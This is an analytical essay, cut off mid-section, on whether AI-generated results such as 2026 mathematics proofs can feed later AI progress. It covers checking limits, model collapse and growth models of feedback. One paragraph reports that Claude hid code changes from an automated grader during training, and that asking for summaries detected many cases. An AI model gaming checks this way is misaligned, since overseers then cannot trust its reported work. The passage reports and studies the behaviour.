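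Training on a model's output doesn't always produce a model better than the best existing ones. Companies routinely train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this illicitly. Such training mostly brings a weaker model closer to a stronger one. For a successor to overtake its predecessor, the training has to add something to the predecessor's output, such as information about which of a thousand attempts was right.

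### Why checking is the limit

Even a good check can fail on hard problems. Suppose a program accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. The table shows what the developer gets from 10,000 attempts.

| Share of attempts that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of training material that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |
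| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% |

The same check that works well on routine exercises produces mostly errors on problems at the edge of the model's ability, where discoveries are likely to be. Formal proof largely avoids this, since a proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof. But the checker verifies only that a statement follows from the axioms, so people or another model must still decide whether the formal statement has the intended meaning and is worth training on.

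An open problem also has no known answer to compare with. A laboratory can use the standard score of 1 or 0 on solved problems, but to train on new results it needs a check that works without a known answer. Proof checkers and running times can provide one. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on such tools a "bottleneck of verifiability", which becomes a problem wherever the right answer is ambiguous.

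Models also learn to exploit weak checks. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated grader to pass. If the grader accepts such an attempt, training makes similar attempts more likely. Anthropic later gave models the records of such sessions and asked them to summarise their work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, so asking for a summary could catch many cases. This would work less well if later models learned to leave the changes out of their summaries.

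### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new methods

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same score, so GRPO has no successful attempt to push the model towards. Researchers disagree about whether this limits reinforcement learning to making a model's existing methods reliable.

They test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 does. If training raises only pass@1, the model has become better at finding solutions it could already reach. If training also raises pass@256, the model can solve problems it previously could not.

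*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the Limit-of-RLVR study, on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), found that standard training often raised success on a single attempt (pass@1) without improving success over many attempts, and sometimes reduced success over many attempts. An invented example with three problems shows how one can rise without the other.

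| Problem | pass@1 before | pass@256 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 99% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 0.1% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0.7% | 41% | 20% | 33% |

The trained model looks almost 30 times better on a single attempt, but it has learned no new solution and has lost a rare one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts this account of standard training but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of practice tasks, can enable the model to solve problems it couldn't before. Without such help, the model has no successes to learn from on the problems that most need new methods. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that successes are especially scarce when a model hasn't seen a subject or style of reasoning before. This would make it harder to train a model directly on an unfamiliar science.

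*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) goes further and argues, from theory and experiments, that reinforcement learning creates new skills by improving the smaller skills that make them up. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would complete the whole solution about 6 times in a million, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on the separate steps raises each to 90%, the chance of completing the solution rises to about 35%. A pass@256 test would count this as a new ability, although the model could already do each step some of the time.

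Researchers on this side of the dispute often use artificial tasks such as Countdown, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target, because they can separate the individual skills from the combination. With ordinary mathematics problems, it is hard to rule out that the model saw a similar solution in pretraining. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek's reasoning models, which began to check their own work during reinforcement learning without being programmed to. Their pretraining text presumably included many examples of people correcting themselves.

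Both sides accept that a model learns little from problems it never solves, and that practice makes its existing skills more reliable. They differ mainly on how far a model can get by combining those skills. Combining them could support a lot of compounding. Once a model can carry out a ten-step solution a third of the time, it can practise problems that need that whole solution as one step. This can continue as long as there are checkable problems at each level of difficulty.

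Greater reliability alone gives a more limited gain. Raising a model's success rate from 2% to 100% cuts the attempts it needs from 50 on average to one, but further training can't repeat that gain on the same problems.

The problems that the model solved in OpenAI's October release could provide a training signal, because each comes with a successful attempt that training could make a successor more likely to repeat. Most of the problems went unsolved, and if attempts were scored only 1 for success or 0 for failure, training would have nothing to reinforce on those problems unless OpenAI found easier versions or a way to reward partial progress, as TTT-Discover does with running times.

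### Model collapse

A laboratory that trains on its own models' output also risks losing rare knowledge. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that generative models deteriorate when each new one trains on the output of the last, losing the rarest material first. Kallel and El Louadi describe this "model collapse" as a statistical effect of repeated training on incomplete samples.

Suppose an idea appears in one of every 1,000 human texts, and a developer trains the next model only on 1,000 texts written by the current model. Even if the current model uses the idea as often as people do, there is a 37% chance that none of its texts will contain it. In that case, the next model can't learn the idea, and neither can its successors. This could harm research, because a discovery may depend on a method that very few researchers use.

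The result is much less alarming when a developer adds AI text to human text instead of replacing the human text. If the developer keeps the human text and adds an equal amount of AI text, the idea appears in at least one text in 2,000, even if the AI text never mentions it. This is closer to what companies do. Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 on a mixture of online text, other datasets, user data and synthetic data, and calls it its new leading model. Synthetic data clearly hasn't ruined the model, though we can't tell whether a different mixture would have worked better.

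Checking results removes errors but doesn't necessarily preserve variety. A proof checker rejects false proofs, but if 99 of 100 valid proofs use the same method, a model trained on them will mostly learn that method. The fall in pass@256 for some models may reflect a similar loss of variety. Developers could keep a few unusual solutions, even when a more common one is shorter.

### A shared archive

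Human text won't protect later models if the archive of human writing itself gets worse. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model an archive, such as Wikipedia, that people and AI both write and learn from. Its size K changes at the rate:

α_H × H + α_A × Q × g − δ × K

Here H is human skill, Q is how much people use AI, and g is the share of AI text that reviewers let in. The α terms set how much people and AI contribute, and δ is how fast material becomes obsolete. Other equations describe the archive's quality, human skill, AI skill and AI use. AI learns partly from the archive and partly from human feedback on its answers.

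In this model, the skill that AI can reach from the archive rises in proportion to the archive's quality but only with the logarithm of its size. If the archive grew from 1,000 items to 10,000 while its quality fell by a quarter, the skill AI could reach would stay the same. Nettasinghe and Zhao simulate nine regimes.

| Regime | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Only people write and learn | Slow, steady growth |
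| Healthy growth | AI adds a little; people learn mainly from the archive | Faster growth, slightly lower quality |
| Healthy growth with strict review | Reviewers accept less AI text | Higher quality and AI skill, smaller archive |
| Inverted flow | AI contributes much more than people | Quality and AI skill fall; human skill stalls |
| Inverted learning | People learn more from AI than from the archive | Human skill, quality and AI skill stagnate |
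| Both inversions | AI dominates writing and learning | Quality and both kinds of skill decline |
| Both inversions with strict review | Reviewers accept only accurate AI text | Quality levels off; both kinds of skill improve |
| Both inversions with strong feedback | AI learns much more from human feedback | AI skill rises while the archive gets worse |
| Oscillation | Loose review, strong feedback, heavy reliance on AI | Repeated booms and busts |

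In the simulation where strict review prevents the decline, Nettasinghe and Zhao also set the rate of human contributions five times as high as in the case where everything declines, and the rate of AI contributions lower. Strict review alone may not have been enough.

Some of the model's pessimism also comes from its assumptions. It sets the accuracy of AI text equal to the archive's quality multiplied by a number below one, so AI text is always worse than the archive's average and can only lower it. A correct proof of a new theorem doesn't fit this assumption. The model also caps AI skill, so none of its regimes could show open-ended compounding. It is better suited to studying how a shared archive might decay than to studying whether AI discoveries can improve it.

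Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the equation for size to Wikipedia, using data from the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after it. The AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96, and the human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22. But they had no count of pages written by AI and used page views as a stand-in for AI use, so the fit can't establish that AI wrote the new pages.

The regime with strong feedback is the closest to a laboratory's own loop, because the AI improves without relying on a good archive. The worse archive would still affect other people and any laboratory whose models learn mainly from public text.

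In another 2026 model, by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people who solve a problem themselves also add a little to common knowledge. If AI solves it for them, they may not. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, the stock of general knowledge G settles where losses equal additions: δG = λe. Here δ is the rate at which knowledge is lost, e is human effort, and λ is how much that effort adds. If effort halves permanently, the stock eventually halves too.

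Whether knowledge collapses in that model depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't estimate. They also assume that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. Recent results in mathematics make that assumption hard to accept, at least for theorems.

### The data bottleneck

In fields without automatic checks, a laboratory may still depend on people for training data. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this dependence will slow AI only briefly. He told Transformer that AI could first automate research on AI, where code is easy to test, and then find a learning algorithm that needs far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible. A small sample of human work might then be enough to confirm that the algorithm works in other fields.

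Reed replies that the shortage would affect AI research itself before such an algorithm existed. Researchers learn from experience how to choose experiments and run large projects, and much of the data that would teach an AI these skills doesn't exist yet. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. Recording a useful amount of footage would take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and developers would then have to learn how to use the recordings. Delays like these could make an intelligence explosion take several years longer.

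Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for leading AI companies. He says the main constraint is human expertise. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails, for example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few to hire. He says rushing the work would "just produce slop". This is compatible with the CSET participant's account of making about a thousand environments with AI tools, since such tools can multiply a specialist's output without replacing their judgement.

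Companies can solve some of these problems with money. They spend much less on outside data than on computing power, so they could afford to hire more experts and record more of their work. But they can't buy results that don't exist yet. If it takes ten years to learn whether a business decision was good, a company can pay for a thousand simulations of it today without knowing which are realistic.

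Davidson's example of the teenager shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that automated researchers will find it soon. Reed doubts they will, because he expects them to be worst at inventing new approaches. Their disagreement depends on how much of AI research a laboratory can automate using the checks it already has. A laboratory can test a faster kernel or check a formal proof, but it has no comparable test for a decision to spend most of a year's computing power on one new design. No laboratory makes enough of those decisions to give a model much practice.

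## Whether AI-made results make later results easier: the evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is the best field for testing whether AI-made results compound, because it has hundreds of them, nearly all dated, and a computer can check many of the proofs. If the results compound, later proofs should use earlier ones and should have been harder to find without them. Some later proofs clearly use earlier ones, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens or how much it helps.

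### From the Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, corrected him. On the site, "open" only meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Publication alone had failed to bring these results to Bloom's attention, and AI partly fixed that. Terence Tao saw literature searches as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

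AI systems solved open problems in 2026, including the unit distance problem in May. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but didn't disclose how many problems it had tried and failed to solve (Willison, 2026).

In September, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to write and check a formal version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, said it appeared to be solved but the proof still needed checking.

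The 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release fall into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. Counting all 372 as solved would give 9%.

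Reports disagree on how many of the results have formal proofs. Hindustan Times counted 127 solved problems with proof code, or 34%. Leech and colleagues and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) both give 42% for OpenAI's repository after its first corrections. In Information Age (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says OpenAI claims formal proofs for 300 main results. These three figures may not count the same thing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company is adding formal proofs as it obtains them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others.

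More results followed in late November. The table shows how far each has been checked, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* and Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026). VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, holds that some formulas are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently with arithmetic operations.

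| Result | Who published it | Checking status |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Several proof checkers accept the formal proof; mathematicians are still studying its ideas |
| VP ≠ VNP, 23 November | Anthropic | Three independent checkers accept the formal proof; no mathematician had checked the paper when it appeared |
| VP ≠ VNP, 23 November | OpenAI | Formal proof published; experts still have to review it |
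| Exact exponent of matrix multiplication and a faster Fourier transform, 24 November | OpenAI | Formal versions of the main claims published |
| Eight smaller copies can cover any three-dimensional convex body, by early December | Google Research and the University of Illinois, with Gemini 4 Carbon | A second AI system wrote a formal proof |

### Proofs that build on OpenAI's

The clearest case of reuse starts with OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It says that every relevant zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region near real part 1, which narrowed as the imaginary part grew. OpenAI's proof shows that no relevant zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

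Other papers soon improved on it. A preprint by Liu appeared on 8 October, two days after the release, and Liu's *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) followed on 12 October. Sang had revised *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) by 15 October.

By then, the mathematicians Cureton and Thorner had also used AxiomProver, a theorem-proving AI, to extend the result to Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role in other number systems. They ruled out zeros with real parts above 31/32. According to *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026), their proof builds on the methods of OpenAI's proof. That paper then uses the new theorem to strengthen two of its own theorems. OpenAI's AI-made proof, the extension and these improvements all came within October.

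This happened much too fast for AxiomProver to have learned the methods in an ordinary training run. It presumably got them from its context or from Cureton and Thorner's instructions. The case is therefore direct evidence against the premise that discoveries help a later model only once they are in its training data, though not evidence that AxiomProver became a better researcher in general.

The two steps in this chain also used the earlier work differently. Cureton and Thorner needed OpenAI's methods, so someone or something had to understand the proof. The paper on Artin characters only needed the theorem to be true. It replaced an older estimate of how many zeros might lie in a region with the new theorem that there are none. A formal proof can make this kind of reuse safe even if nobody understands it.

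Not everyone relies on the formal proof yet. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) also uses OpenAI's result, but only as a stated assumption, because independent mathematicians had not confirmed it. Research can continue this way while others check the proof, but the new bound stays conditional until they confirm it. Leech and colleagues consider this formal statement fairly trustworthy because it is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

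If Alpöge's proof is right, the attempts to lower 7/8 for the original zeta function became obsolete after about six weeks. The theorem about Dedekind zeta functions did not, because the original hypothesis doesn't imply it. A later discovery can therefore make part of a chain of results redundant, so simply counting citations would overstate what the chain achieved.

Results within the October release also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cite the proof about zeta zeros. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results, both unconfirmed at the time. If each of these three proofs independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 73%. OpenAI had already lost three manuscripts to a single sign error.

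Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, gives an example from computer science. One of OpenAI's proofs shows that three-layer circuits for a certain problem must be large. Xie used a lemma from that proof to derive a limit for every fixed number of layers, though the full proof of that limit is still to appear in a separate paper.

These are a few cases from 372 families, and the result with the longest chain of follow-ups is one of the most famous. Most of the other families might have led to nothing so far. Some follow-ups are small improvements to a single number, which mathematicians would expect after any breakthrough.

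### How reusable the proofs are

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written libraries of formal mathematics. In these libraries, a fact proved as a named result can be used in other proofs, but an "inline claim" can be used only within the longer proof that contains it. An author can also mark a result private, which prevents other files from using it.

| | Mathlib, the main human-written library | Two other human-written libraries | Four AI-generated libraries |
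|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 | 0.31 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Share of results marked private | 1% | 3% to 4% | 14% to 37% |
| Share of text in results used exactly once | 31% | 36% to 43% | 37% to 61% |

AI systems tend to write formal proofs as long, self-contained arguments, which makes their parts harder to reuse in other proofs. But the last row is less clear-cut, since two of the AI-generated libraries fall in the same range as the smaller human-written ones. People have also spent years tidying Mathlib. Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs has about as many inline claims as the AI-generated libraries, so some of the difference comes from the purpose of each library.

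A later model could fix some of this. Existing software can turn inline claims into separate lemmas, and removing a "private" label is trivial. Finding the useful claim may be harder, especially in a proof as long as Alpöge's, which has 17 million lines.

Several of OpenAI's proofs are also hard to build on because, as Xie found, they show that something exists without producing a usable example. One search for a counterexample involves 2^217. Mathematicians can still use the theorems, but they have no practical example to study or adapt.

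### How much of each jump came from a new model

The run of results may be due to better models rather than to earlier AI proofs. In September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. This suggests that the new model was the main cause. But OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, which may have included AI-made proofs.

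The solution rates don't help much in judging whether earlier results make later ones easier. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier announcement implied a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% in October. The model presumably hadn't got worse, so OpenAI may have given it harder problems or less computing time, or counted differently.

Costs are also hard to compare. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the three hours of computing per result in October cost $100 to $1,000, which is less than OpenAI's limit of $2,000 per result in August. But that limit applied to ten selected results, while the October figure is an average over hundreds of other problems.

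Some of the October results may not have needed the new model. thezvi quotes one user who says that agents running on available models had already solved some of the problems, and who wonders what share required the unreleased one. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

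A second run of the same model on the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems could show whether it has run out of ones it can solve, but OpenAI hasn't published one. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) gives a reason to expect less from a second run. It takes pairs of proofs of the same proposition and divides the number of earlier results that both cite by the number that either cites. Three runs of Anthropic's Opus averaged 0.68 when compared with one another, but 0.37 when compared with human proofs. If two proofs cite ten results each, they share about eight at the first figure and about five at the second. Repeated runs may therefore try much the same approach. But these were correct proofs, and a model's failed attempts at an open problem may vary more.

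Anthropic published its proof of VP ≠ VNP about six hours before OpenAI published its own, and РБК-Україна reports that the approaches differ in part. If neither company drew on the other's work, they probably had something else in common. Both may have had a new model that was just good enough to solve the problem, or both models may have used the same recent results, possibly including some from October. One company may also have already had a proof and published it when the other did.

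An experiment could separate the effect of a better model from the effect of earlier proofs. Researchers would choose problems that are still open and give an older and a newer model, both with training cutoffs before October, the same computing time on each. Each model would attempt every problem twice, once with a searchable copy of OpenAI's October proofs and once without. The numbers below are invented.

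| Problems solved out of 1,000 | Without the October proofs | With the October proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 66 |
| Newer model | 120 | 150 |

In this example, the better model alone doubles the number of solutions, while the proofs add 10% for the older model and 25% for the newer one. Most of the jump from 60 to 150 would come from the new model, but better models would also get more out of earlier results.

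Several existing models have early enough training cutoffs, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers would need to block web access and exclude problems that follow immediately from an October theorem. They would also need to choose the problems without looking at the October proofs, because a set drawn only from neighbouring topics would exaggerate the benefit. The experiment would measure only how much the proofs help when a model has them in its context. A developer would have to train two new models to measure what the proofs add as training data.

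### Known methods and new ones

Xie's survey is the most detailed attempt so far to identify what is new in the October release. It covers 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous. AI systems read each proof, picked out its main techniques and usually searched for earlier versions of them, so the verdicts are provisional.

Many of the proofs apply an old theorem where nobody seems to have tried it before. For example, a 1983 theorem about certain maps helps settle a question about Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra. Xie also found lemmas and constructions that seem new, including the one about circuits. None of the 38 families contained a new foundational theory on the scale of the biggest in modern mathematics.

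Some results seem more novel than they are because they omit citations. Xie found that the summary of the model's reasoning for one proof mentions a related earlier work six times, but the paper doesn't cite it. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The November results may fit this account less well. Root.cz reports that several of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, the grids of numbers that generalise matrices, and suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field, might not be far away. If one framework did help with several problems, that would be better evidence of compounding than the same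 number of unrelated theorems. But experts have had little time to study the framework, and it may again turn out to be an existing theory applied more widely.

The Riemann hypothesis should be a good test of whether AI-made results make later results easier. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution will need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Not long before Alpöge's announcement, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof may contain the new mathematics he expected, or the problem may have needed less of it than people thought. The proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

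The dispute over novelty matters less for compounding than it might seem, because known methods, applied widely, can still open up new work. According to Leech and colleagues, the stated contribution of OpenAI's proof about zeta zeros was to make two existing methods of comparison work together. Yet it produced a theorem that, in the number theorist Frank Calegari's words, "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH [the Riemann hypothesis]", and other work quickly built on it.

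Choosing the next problem may be a more serious limit. Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences quoted by Nakanune.ru, points out that AI is solving problems that people posed and hasn't yet been shown to formulate its own. People directed at least some of the follow-ups to the October release, which is consistent with his point. If later models can't choose good problems, results in mathematics may compound only as fast as people can supply good problems.

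### Whether people have to understand the results first

The October release also tests the literature route, because OpenAI put hundreds of results online at once without peer review. Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague saw that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it dismissed at least one of the best-known results as a serious hallucination. If that result is correct, a model that rejects it can't build on it, but Lee doesn't establish whether the model or the result was wrong.

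The result about zeta zeros was easier to build on. Free Press Journal reports that people edited the paper to make it more readable. The result also had a formal proof, a short statement and obvious uses, so its quick follow-ups may be a poor guide to how soon other mathematicians will use an average paper from the release.

An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study said publication was only a first step towards human understanding. It had already asked AI companies to stop testing closed models on advanced open problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. The Fields medallists' open letter raised a similar concern. If the critics are right, people will be slow to extract methods from these papers or to suggest new problems based on them.

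Mathematicians might also become more cautious about sharing unfinished work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on their own Navier–Stokes proof, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Buckmaster has also said it is unclear whether mathematicians who use AI models unknowingly give the models information that helps them reach a solution first. If so, unpublished ideas can reach a model, but fear of this could lead mathematicians to keep problems and partial results to themselves, leaving both them and the models with less to build on.

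There may also be fewer mathematicians in future to work on understanding AI proofs. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that mathematicians are divided between excitement and alarm, and that some worry about the value of graduate study. If fewer students train as mathematicians, AI itself will have to do more of this work.

The early follow-ups show that this isn't always an obstacle. Neither Cureton and Thorner nor Liu waited for peer review, which can take years for a long technical paper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed in August that the unit distance result from May had "already inspired further developments". A few experts with AI tools can evidently build on a result long before most mathematicians have understood it, at least when the result is important enough to attract them.

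### From matrix multiplication to better AI

A faster way to multiply matrices could help train the next model. The standard method needs about n³ steps for two n × n matrices. Mathematicians had brought the exponent down to about 2.37 in theory, and OpenAI's October proof lowered it to 2.25. In November, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the exponent cannot go below 2.25.

For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would cut the number of steps a thousandfold, all else equal. But the exponent leaves out a constant factor, which can be enormous. If each step of the new method took a million times as much work, the method would be a thousand times slower than the old one at this size and would match its speed only at 100 million rows.

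The October proof doesn't provide an algorithm, according to Xie, and thezvi quotes an assessment that nobody has yet found a case where the result makes multiplication faster in practice. November's version may be easier to turn into code, but Root.cz notes that its usefulness depends on how well it runs on real hardware. The usefulness of OpenAI's new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, also depends on this. The algorithm reduces the number of steps from roughly n log n to n√(log n), which for a million data points is at most a 4.5-fold reduction before any constant factor.

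If the November proofs are right, they also leave nothing more to gain on either theoretical measure. Later models could look for practical algorithms, but further research could not lower the exponent below 2.25. Some mathematical discoveries end a line of progress instead of speeding it up. For now, this mathematics seems more likely to make the next model a better researcher by providing checked proofs to train on.

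## How strong the feedback must be for progress to sustain itself

For AI progress to sustain itself, AI's help with research has to grow faster than research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues built a growth model to compare the two. Using rough figures for 2026, they estimate that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. But several of those figures are very uncertain, and replacing one of them with another published estimate reverses the result.

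### A growth model with AI in the loop

The starting point is a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas depend on the number of researchers and the existing stock of ideas. Here the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Better algorithms raised A 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, as measured by the training compute needed to match the language model GPT-2.

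Apart from a constant, the yearly gain in A is:

L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent on A, 1 − β, is the direct elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly gain rises when A rises by 1%. If this elasticity were above 1, progress would accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research.

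This basic model can produce a one-off leap. Suppose staff numbers grow at a steady rate, λ equals β, and a new AI tool makes every researcher four times as productive. A grows faster at first, but researchers also reach the harder ideas sooner, so the growth rate falls back to what it was before. A ends up four times as high as it would have been without the tool.

To create a loop, Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, C, which rises with A and also speeds up research. Suppose A rises by 1%. The yearly gain then rises for two reasons: researchers have more ideas to work with, and they have more capable AI to help them. But a stock that is 1% larger needs a yearly gain that is 1% larger just to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Growth therefore speeds up only if:

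direct elasticity + (effect of A on C × effect of C on the yearly gain) > 1

Both effects in the brackets are elasticities too. Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.25, and a 1% rise in A raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% rise in capability raises the yearly gain by 1%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If it raises the yearly gain by 2%, the sum is 1.25. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes if the first takes a year and the number of researchers stays fixed.

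| Doubling of A | Months if the sum is 0.75 | Months if the sum is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.3 | 10.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 7.1 |
| Tenth | 57 | 2.5 |

The closest match to the feedback coefficient is the loop's part of the sum divided by 1 minus the direct elasticity. That gives 0.67 for the middle column and 1.33 for the right-hand one, and the threshold is again 1. Below the threshold, the two models behave differently. In the earlier example, with a feedback coefficient of 0.5, the total gain stopped at 6 doublings. In the growth model, progress slows but never stops, because the researchers keep working. A weak loop therefore means that AI's help can't keep speeding up AI progress, not that progress will end.

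The elasticities can also change as A grows. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only halves, so the loop fades unless AI learns to improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

They also distinguish the skills the loop needs from those that matter to everyone else. Better algorithms might make AI much better at optimising code, which would be enough to sustain the loop, without making it much better at other work.

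### What delay does and what loss does

The growth model assumes that a discovery helps research immediately, but a real discovery takes time to reach the next model. Suppose an extra gain in research ability, x, follows this rule:

yearly growth of x = 2 × (x as it was τ years ago) − 1 × (x now)

The 2 represents the help that earlier gains provide through new models, and the 1 represents the drag from harder research. If x grows at a steady rate g, its value τ years ago was e^(−gτ) times its current value, so g must satisfy g = 2e^(−gτ) − 1. The table gives g for three delays and shows what happens if some of the help is lost on the way.

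| Delay | Growth rate a year if all the help arrives | If half arrives | If 40% arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |
| One year | 0.37 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two years | 0.24 | 0 | −0.07 |

If all the help arrives immediately, x grows by a factor of about 22,000 in ten years. A one-year delay reduces that factor to 42, and a two-year delay reduces it to 11, but x still compounds under any finite delay. Losing half of the help stops the compounding, whatever the delay. If more than half is lost, x shrinks, and a longer delay only makes it shrink more slowly.

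The rule is a simple case of Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 2 when all the help arrives. Loss lowers that number directly. More staff and chips leave it unchanged, because they speed up the help and the drag equally, but they do make a growing loop grow faster. With a one-year delay, ten times as much research a year would raise the growth rate from 0.37 to 0.63. No amount of research could raise it above 0.69, which is one doubling per delay.

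Secrecy can also be a loss. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own discoveries, and each would add 0.4 to the other's by sharing its results. Neither can sustain the loop alone, but sharing would raise both to 1.1. A laboratory that trains on its own unpublished results shortens its delay, but if both keep everything private, they may lose the feedback that would have taken them over the threshold.

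Burtsev also shows how a loop can start above the threshold and fall below it. Suppose the current approach to AI has a capability ceiling of 1, and the drag at capability x is 2 ÷ (1 − x). If each gain returns help worth 4, the reproduction number starts at 2, falls to 1 halfway to the ceiling, and keeps falling. A new approach to AI could raise the ceiling and restart the compounding.

A fixed delay in each round of feedback rules out the infinite growth that some simple models predict. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows each year by its own square. If the feedback is instantaneous, the quantity reaches infinity after one year. If each round takes a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but the quantity never reaches infinity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that infinite growth would require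 the time per round to shrink towards zero, which it considers highly unlikely.

The same paper warns against relying on an elasticity estimated from a few years of data. A sum above 1 today is some evidence that an explosion is possible, but the elasticities may differ at the next level of capability. The measurement therefore can't confirm an explosion or rule one out.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

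To compare their model with data, Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as three factors whose product must exceed 1:

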